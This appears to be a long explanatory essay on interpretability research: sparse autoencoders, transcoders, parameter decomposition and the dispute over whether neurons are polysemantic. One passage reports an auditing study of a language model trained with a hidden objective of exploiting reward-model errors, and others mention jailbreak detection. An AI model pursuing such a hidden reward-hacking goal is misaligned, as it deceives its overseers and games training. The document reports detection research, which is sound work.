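*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for data that were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data. Probes trained on autoencoder latents did better than logistic regression, a standard linear method, on some datasets but worse on average. Combining them with ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

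Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments do not test whether a dictionary has found the right features, because even with a perfect dictionary, a probe that uses only a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the dictionary had not found the right concepts.

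The objection is fair for probes limited to a few latents, but it doesn't apply to another DeepMind result. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions. This probe could use every direction, yet it did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe trained on the original activations. The reconstructions must therefore have lost information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder to read.

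Dictionaries also did poorly in a comparison of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe. The score, from 0 to 2, combined presence of the desired concept, fluency and instruction-following. Prompting the model scored 0.89, steering with the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples scored 0.24, and steering with dictionary latents scored 0.17. Later researchers used labelled examples to choose better latents and came close to the benchmark's results for fine-tuning, though not for prompting, so some of the weakness was due to the original choice of latents.

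### Finding what nobody has labelled

Probes need labelled examples, so the case for dictionaries is stronger where there are none. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found dictionaries useful for checking data. Using the latents, they discovered accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and removed these differences before comparing methods. They note that this may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have relied on the same clues, but they think they could have found the problem without a dictionary.

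Marks and colleagues used latents to correct a classifier that identified people's professions from biographies. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. According to Shi and colleagues, a person examined the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier in Pythia 70M and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random latents left it at 24%. Marks later noted that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

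An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no labelled examples. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective: to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders that companies use in training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find it.

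This is the best practical result for dictionaries, but it does not show that the teams needed them. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, was a good baseline in the same game. An auditor with the weights but not the training data could not use semantic search, and would need a dictionary more.

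## What reading the weights adds

Recorded activations cover only the inputs somebody has tried. If a model misbehaves after one rare phrase that none of the recorded texts contains, the recordings will not reveal the problem, however well a dictionary decodes them. The weights determine what the model would do with that phrase and with every other input. Full access includes the exact value of every weight, so reading them might seem to make inference unnecessary.

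Reading the weights does not get around superposition, because the weights connect neurons and residual stream dimensions, not features. Working out how features connect requires knowing their directions, so a researcher still depends on the same uncertain dictionaries used to interpret activations. Even if every direction in the dictionary were right, superposition would still cause a problem, because the connections between features also have to share the same weights.

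### Connections between features

Suppose one feature writes the direction u into the residual stream and a later feature reads the stream with weights v. Each unit of the first feature's activation then adds the dot product v·u to the second feature's readout. If an attention head carries the information from one token to another, its weight matrix M is applied to u first, and the amount added is v·(Mu). Researchers call either number a virtual weight because it is computed from the model's stored weights rather than stored itself.

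For some latents, virtual weights are informative without any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied each latent's direction by the weights that turn the stream into scores for the next token. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing such a latent from Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison latent did.

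Other virtual weights mean nothing. Take the three directions A, B and C from before, 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, and suppose the next layer only has to copy each feature. The intended connections are 1 from each feature to its own copy and 0 everywhere else. If the layer reads each feature along its own direction, the virtual weights are:

| From | To copy of A | To copy of B | To copy of C |
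|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| B | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| C | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The six entries of −1/2 are interference weights, connections that exist only because the features share dimensions. Someone reading the table might conclude that the network treats A as evidence against B. Different reading weights would not remove the interference, because the three directions add up to zero. For any v, the connections from A, B and C must therefore also add up to zero, so if the connection from A is 1, those from B and C must add up to −1.

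In this table, the real connections are easy to pick out by size. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network on a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and its real and interference weights overlapped in size. For a simpler example, they trained a second network from another seed. Only the real connections were similar in both networks, but few people could afford to retrain a large language model to make this comparison.

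In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference in a trained one-layer transformer. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to an output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

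Turner and colleagues could identify this connection because they had the training text to compare it with. They estimated how much each virtual weight changed the model's output across about 537 million tokens. Removing the least effective 70% raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But in a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights improved predictions on average. They estimated that keeping 90% of the total improvement would require at least 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better set of features would reduce this number.

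Filtering with data also loses some of the advantage of reading the weights, because a connection that never matters on recorded text might matter after a rare phrase. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think safety researchers can probably ignore these weights for the most part, but they are not fully convinced.

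### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Virtual weights describe linear paths, but much of a transformer's computation passes through the nonlinear neurons in its feed-forward blocks. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1) from two features p and q. Raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect when q is 0 but raises the neuron's activation by 1 when q is 1, so no single number describes p's effect on the activation.

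A transcoder avoids this by replacing the block. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict the block's output from the block's input. Each latent reads one direction and writes one, so a virtual weight can connect it to latents in other layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to the output of their own block and of every later one. It trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and, with up to 30 million latents, on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

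When all the blocks in the 18-layer model were replaced, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because they excluded any where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small.

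Such a replacement is too inaccurate to explain the original on its own, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. If a block outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.6, 1), they add the missing (0.4, 0) as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others. The corrected model then gives the same output as the original on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is right, because the correction would make any transcoder match. An error node affects later parts of the model but has no incoming connections, so the corrected model doesn't explain how the error node's value arises.

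An attribution graph shows how the active latents, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes contribute to the output. The strength of a connection is the source's activation times the virtual weight. For example, a latent with an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to another latent contributes 1 to it. All the contributions to the second latent add up to its readout before the nonlinearity. Inactive latents contribute nothing, so most interference weights don't appear in the graph. Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. However, each graph explains only one prompt, whereas the weights apply to all prompts.

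The graphs also need pruning to be readable, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. Since attention is frozen, a graph can show what information moved between two tokens but not why the model attended to one of them.

To check whether the original network uses the same mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues changed latents and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. Goodfire instead tested a transcoder on a task whose mechanism researchers had already partly traced through neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. The neurons found earlier favour years above whatever year the prompt contains.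 Some of the transcoder's latents favoured large years regardless of the input, so one of them could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. This mismatch shows that a transcoder can divide up a computation quite differently from the network. It does not prove the whole graph wrong, because Goodfire chose these latents from the graph for a single prompt and measured each one in isolation.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the method gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, according to *Circuit Tracing*, an outside summary by Knowledge Atlas. The figure depends on what the researchers found satisfying, and a satisfying graph can still leave out much of the computation.

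### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and divides its weights into pieces. The simplest piece of a weight table has one reading direction v and one writing direction u. It computes v·h from the activations h and adds that multiple of u to the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for pieces that meet four conditions:

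1. Together they add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The training procedure allows more pieces than a table has rows or columns, as superposition requires, and keeps any remainder small. A second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The procedure multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1, runs the model and penalises any change in its output. It picks some values of m at random and finds others by searching for those that change the output most. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage pieces that are important on many inputs.

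The third condition rules out explanations that work only by luck. If one piece adds 1 to a neuron and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, even though the network depends on each when the other is present. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more realistic case. After "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Keeping only six pieces raised this to 0.895, which looks like a complete explanation. But when a search partly restored the removed pieces in the most damaging way it could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce "her" but cannot suppress the rival predictions that other pieces support. A set of 150 pieces kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of attack.

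Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they decomposed all of it except the tables that convert between tokens and the stream. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 at each token. Allowing up to four times as many pieces did not increase the number in use, so the method seems to avoid the splitting that affects dictionaries. When only the important pieces were kept, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. That is close to the 10% that Gao and colleagues found for one layer of GPT-4, though here the pieces replaced nearly the whole network.

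The decomposition does not fully meet the third condition. A 20-step search for damaging combinations moved the model's predictions a moderate distance from the original (0.83, where 0 means no change), but a 320-step search moved them to 40. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think perfect robustness is the right goal, because a search can also exploit random interference between pieces that the network does not use. They are unsure how much robustness is enough.

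Work on larger models has covered only parts of them. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a method that looks only for the pieces that process chosen inputs and puts everything else into one catch-all piece. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to a 12-block transformer and removed memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. The narrower search needs less computation, but the inputs have to be chosen in advance, so it does not help with a phrase that nobody has thought to include.

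The largest model is Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, but Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed only one of its weight tables. They also tested one table from Gemma 2 2B. A language model had to pick which of five examples did not activate a piece, when the other four did. It succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

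Their method learns the pieces together with a dictionary of activations, because a weight table on its own has many possible decompositions. Consider a table that copies two numbers, x and y. One way to split it is into a piece that copies x and a piece that copies y. Another is into a piece that carries their sum and a piece that carries their difference:

(x, y) = ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2) + ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2)

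Both splits add up to exactly the same weights. The first needs fewer pieces per input if x and y are rarely active together, but how often that happens depends on the inputs and can't be read from the weights alone, so parameter decomposition needs recorded activations too. It also assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and somebody has to choose how to measure simplicity and how much accuracy to give up for fewer pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of simplicity and no reason to think theirs is the best.

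### Computing takes more room than storing

The weights limit how much can stay hidden in a network. Storing a feature takes only a direction that does not overlap too much with the others, but computing the feature takes weights. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on how many weights this computation requires.

For example, suppose a network has to permute n features, turning each input feature into a different output feature. There are n! ways to pair inputs with outputs, and each needs a different setting of the weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(n!) bits, which is roughly n log₂ n. For a million features, this is about 18 million bits. Adler and Shavit proved a bound of this order for permutations and for computing "a and b" for many pairs of features, even if the network is allowed some errors.

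A network with a fixed number of layers, each of width m, has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least of order √(n log n) to compute n features. Adler and Shavit also built networks of width about √n log n that compute them, so the bound can't be raised much. Storing n features requires a width of order log n when at most two are active at once. With natural logarithms and no constants, a million features need about 14 dimensions to store and between 3,700 and 14,000 neurons to compute.

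The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, which by itself would leave almost unlimited room for hidden variables. The number a network can compute grows slightly more slowly than the number of its weights. That limit is still high. At one bit per weight, 100 billion weights could compute about 3 billion features, and Olah and colleagues already worry that their transcoders will eventually need billions. The limit also applies only to networks that must be able to handle any pairing. A regular pairing, such as moving every feature along by one place, might need far fewer weights.

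Training does not necessarily find such efficient solutions, but small networks do learn to share neurons between features. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compute absolute values. In one pattern they found, a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature a and −1/2 for feature b, and output weights of 1/2 for |a| and 2 for |b|. When b is −1 and a is 0, the neuron's activation is 1/2, and it correctly adds 1 to the output for |b|. When a is 1 and b is 0, it correctly adds 1 to the output for |a| but wrongly adds 4 to the output for |b|. Another neuron strongly inhibits that output. Anyone reading only the first neuron's weights would wrongly conclude that the network raises its output for |b| whenever a is positive.

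Evidence from larger examples is mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. A later study found that the training target accidentally mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. In 2026 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did get a network to compute features with shared neurons, by penalising the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

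### Training networks with few connections

Developers can train a network to have less superposition from the start, instead of untangling its features afterward. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero. A feature spread over 50 neurons needs at least 50 nonzero weights to write it and 50 more to read it, so limiting the number of nonzero weights favors keeping each feature in a few neurons. The researchers then pruned the network separately for each task, which left circuits simple enough to trace weight by weight.

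In Turner and colleagues' summary of the results, sparser weights made the networks easier to interpret but less capable, although larger networks improved the trade-off. They also describe a replication by Drori, which found that the circuits, though small and interpretable, can be unfaithful to what the network computes. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same problem with their six pieces for "her", and expect it wherever researchers choose a circuit only by how well it performs with the rest of the network removed. Researchers therefore need further interventions to show that a circuit is the one the intact network uses.

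## Whether individual neurons are as mixed as the objection assumes

OpenAI's developers forced their sparse transformers to keep each feature in a few neurons. If ordinary training has a similar effect, premise 3 of the objection is wrong for the neurons inside feed-forward blocks, and a researcher can read many of the important variables directly from a recording. Most interpretability researchers had given up on this possibility by 2023, but several groups returned to it in 2026.

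### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The cat-and-car neuron is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented it as mixing unrelated concepts, and it became the standard example of polysemanticity.

The evidence from language models was statistical. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then tested how well each description predicted its neuron's activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, according to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

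Some early results were more encouraging. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes limited to a fixed number of neurons. A single neuron seemed to be enough to detect some features, while others appeared only in combinations of neurons.

### Small circuits made of neurons

A circuit is the part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers often built circuits from dictionary latents because they expected circuits of neurons to be large and unreadable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

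They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this choice and kept the top k. They fixed all the others at their average activation over the dataset, then measured

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m is the margin by which the model scores the right verb form above the wrong one, and "none" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. If the margin is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.8 with only the neurons outside the circuit set to their averages, faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also set the circuit's neurons to their averages and left the others alone, which should bring the margin close to 0 if the circuit is complete.

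Earlier researchers had built circuits from MLP outputs, the vectors that feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues built them from the neurons' activations, one step earlier, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. The nonlinearity gives activations a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. For example, one neuron might carry the information that the subject is plural, and its output weights might spread this over all 4,096 numbers in the stream. A circuit of activations would then need one unit to represent it, while a circuit of output coordinates might need thousands.

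The first circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents. Arora and colleagues had estimated each neuron's influence with Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the change in the neuron's activation between two sentences by the output's average sensitivity to that neuron at points in between. They closed the gap by switching to RelP, which calculates the sensitivity in a simplified copy of the network, with the nonlinear parts frozen at their values for a given sentence. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, which were always run on the original network. Neurons had therefore looked worse than latents partly because researchers were choosing the wrong neurons.

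The model has 458,752 neurons, so 200 is a tiny share. The figure of 200 counts a neuron at two different tokens as two units. But the circuit only needs to carry the difference between singular and plural, because attention keeps running as usual and the averages supply whatever the test sentences have in common.

A sparse circuit can also contain neurons with several meanings. Suppose the neuron active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text helps a model format citations. It could belong to a very small circuit for that task despite its response to Korean, because the test would contain no Korean. The experiment shows that few neurons matter for agreement, but it doesn't show whether those neurons also do other things.

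Neurons seem to keep their roles during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the smallest set of neurons that provides at least half of the control over agreement in the Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this set had 42 neurons after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. The paper concludes that circuits become sparser after a model has learned agreement, though the decline in this model was not steady. The set's membership was more stable than its size. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 had been in it at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in it at the end of training.

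### Groups of neurons that recur

Arora and colleagues chose the behaviour first and then looked for its neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started with the neurons instead. They found the most influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for each of ten million prompts, grouped those that were influential on the same prompts unusually often, and tested the groups on new prompts.

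After "an", one group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel. Silencing these six neurons moved the model's predictions by a median of 4.99, on a scale where 0 means no change. Silencing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, except four that are influential on a large share of all prompts, moved the predictions by 0.053.

The six neurons largely duplicate one another. Silencing any one of them, even the strongest, leaves the predictions almost unchanged. Someone who silenced neurons one at a time, as Olah's list of advantages might suggest, would conclude that none of the six mattered. Not all groups are this redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, silencing a single neuron raised the measure from 0.05 to 7.37.

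Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They accounted for 12 or more layers on 3.3% of the prompts. Of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified, most complete common phrases or suppress particular words, and under 4% retrieve facts or compute. The method looked only at the last token and could have missed many groups, so the other prompts do not necessarily depend on mixed neurons. Still, the case for small groups of neurons is strongest for grammar and stock phrases, and much weaker for the reasoning that a safety researcher would most want to read.

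Arora and colleagues found some multi-step reasoning with their method. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

### How many neurons each token needs

A broader test keeps only the most active neurons at every token and measures how well the network still predicts ordinary text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Such a model divides each feed-forward block into many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that keeping the strongest 320 and setting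 the rest to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.

This result excluded a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%. Choosing the strongest neurons from all the experts together reduced the share to 12%.

inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

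| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the count still rises. These counts are far above the 200 neurons for agreement because the neurons have to preserve the whole prediction, and all the others are set to zero instead of to their averages. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had one clear meaning, a complete account of a single token would be too long for a person to read.

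A neuron's selectivity can also come from the router, because a neuron that receives only similar tokens has little opportunity to respond to different ones. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

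According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Tigges and colleagues also divided each neuron's activity into combinations of a context and a reason for firing in it, and found that most neurons had only one. They also showed that automatically written descriptions could predict a neuron's behaviour. These findings bear more directly on whether neurons are mixed than the pruning result does.

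### Cammarata's case against superposition

The current dispute began on 15 October 2026 with an essay by Cammarata. Tigges and colleagues wrote its technical companion. Cammarata helped establish superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons but now thinks this was a mistake.

On the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, which appear in a cat's face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell leave it inactive. The new label therefore accounts for more than the original two examples, and it is also consistent with the images that don't activate the neuron.

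Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The same neuron can be both a V detector and a detector of cats and cars. A later neuron that takes input from unit 55 receives one number, which doesn't show whether the V belonged to a cat or a car. If later processing depends on that difference, the information has to come from other neurons.

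Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that might show this kind of storage.

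The late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. In versions of the same size, retrained on the same data with later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. This held across a 300-fold range of network sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but they did not pack unrelated things together. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues responded differently to a shortage of space, which is evidence that their result does not carry over to image networks of this type.

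Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is a natural extension of the last, whereas under superposition the combinations would be arbitrary.

This explanation makes a neuron's history easier to understand, but a recording of the neuron is still ambiguous. A high activation could mean "iy" or "do it yourself", and a researcher has to check other neurons or the text to find out which.

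### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata's figures for language models contrast sharply with the one from 2023. About 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole. A preliminary audit found one main job for about 90% of these poles, two related jobs for another 7%, and no satisfactory explanation for 2% to 4%.

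| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Test | A short description predicts over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The first and last columns differ in every row. Even the first two columns, which cover the same network, use different tests. OpenAI's test required a good description as well as a simple neuron, so a neuron with one meaning failed if GPT-4 described that meaning badly. The test also counted weak activations, which someone judging a neuron's main job can largely ignore.

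Suppose that a neuron activates at strength 10 on one token in a thousand, always for the same reason, and at strength 1 on a fifth of the other tokens, for no known reason. A description that perfectly predicts the strong activations would explain less than 40% of the variance, because the weak ones are much more common. The neuron would fail the 2023 test even though it responds strongly to only one thing.

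Sampling error matters less, since with 500 neurons it is only about four percentage points either way. GPT-2 XL has not changed, so the large rise in its figure must come from better tools, a looser test or both. Zvi Mowshowitz also warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement, though he considers the work important.

### What counts as one job

In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

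Cammarata's essay accepts that the exact percentage depends on where one draws the line. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether it has one job or three depends on how weak an activation the observer is willing to count. Cammarata thinks the number matters little, and that the reason things share a neuron matters more. In smaller samples, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

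That answer is reasonable if the question is whether superposition explains polysemanticity. It is less helpful to someone who wants to use a neuron as an alarm, because related meanings can cause false alarms as easily as unrelated ones. Human judgement of what a neuron represents is also uncertain. Annotators found patterns even in random directions of BERT, so any count of neurons with a single meaning should be compared with a count for random directions.

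Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a full account of what a neuron does, Hindustan Times reports. For example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to check.

One partial reply is that if a combination of two neurons has an effect that neither has alone, something later in the network has to respond to the combination, and often this will be another neuron. A researcher who understood every later neuron would then find the one for pointed socks. Cammarata argues similarly that each explained neuron narrows the possible explanations of the neurons around it, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about. But this requires understanding nearly every neuron, including its weak and rare activations,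 and the 2% to 4% that nobody has explained could include the one that matters. Interpretability is also meant to help anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has seen, as testingthewaters points out, and descriptions based on ordinary text may not cover those.

Researchers can also judge a neuron by what it does to the rest of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" on both prompts. An automatic description of when it activates didn't mention the name.

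Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Their finding is stronger evidence against mixing than top activations alone would be, because they tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. It also shows how two observers can disagree about the same neuron when one looks at its inputs and the other at its output.

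Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons therefore share the main weakness of dictionary latents, which also do worse than simple probes when labels are available, but unlike latents, they need no extra training.

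### The residual stream

Everything so far concerns neurons inside feed-forward blocks. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates would not be readable even if each of those neurons had a single meaning.

The residual stream is also much narrower than the set of neurons that write to it. According to its published configuration, Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons for every dimension. Each neuron writes along one direction in the stream, so these directions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the compression to be in the stream and not in the neurons, because the stream needs it more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that when Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model's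 weights, they found fewer working pieces in the feed-forward blocks than there were neurons. This last argument depends on the decomposition, which did not fully pass its own robustness tests.

Even if any two neurons overlap very little, the overlaps add up. With 458,752 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity can't be much below 1/64, which is also typical of random directions. If k other neurons write along random directions at strength 1, the interference in a plain readout of one neuron's direction has a standard deviation of √k/64. With 4,096 neurons active, under 1% of the total, the interference is as large as the signal. The models of about this size that inneratom-ai tested need more than 100,000 neurons per token, though not at equal strength.

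Decoding every neuron's activation from the stream would therefore be hopeless, but nobody has to do it. With full access, the stream at any depth is

starting vector for the token + Σ aᵢuᵢ + everything attention has added

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which the researcher has recorded, and uᵢ is its output direction, which is a column of the weight table W₂. Both are exact. In terms of the earlier equation h = Wf, the file gives W for the neurons' contributions and the recording gives f, with no dictionary to train and no reconstruction error.

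If three neurons write along the earlier directions A, B and C, their contributions cancel when all three have an activation of 1. The stream is then the same as if all three activations were 0, but a recording of the neurons shows three 1s. The researcher has information that the later layers lack, since those layers receive only the stream and cannot respond to activations that have cancelled out. A list of what the neurons wrote therefore does not by itself show what the later layers used.

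To get that account, a researcher must determine which earlier neurons' contributions matter to which later neurons. A neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B receives the sum of contributions from 444,416 earlier neurons, and the dot product of its input weights with each of their output directions is known exactly. Many of those dot products may be interference. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) found that in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, a small subset of earlier contributions is enough to preserve a neuron's activation when the rest are replaced with averages. The method ranked contributions using both the weights and recorded activations, so it did not identify the important ones from the weights alone.

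The variable that a later layer uses may also be a sum over several neurons, like the group of six that promotes vowels after "an". Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Researchers have to infer such groups, as they do latents, but the inference has a better basis because the neurons in a group are real units of the network. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one description is often enough for all the layers that use it.

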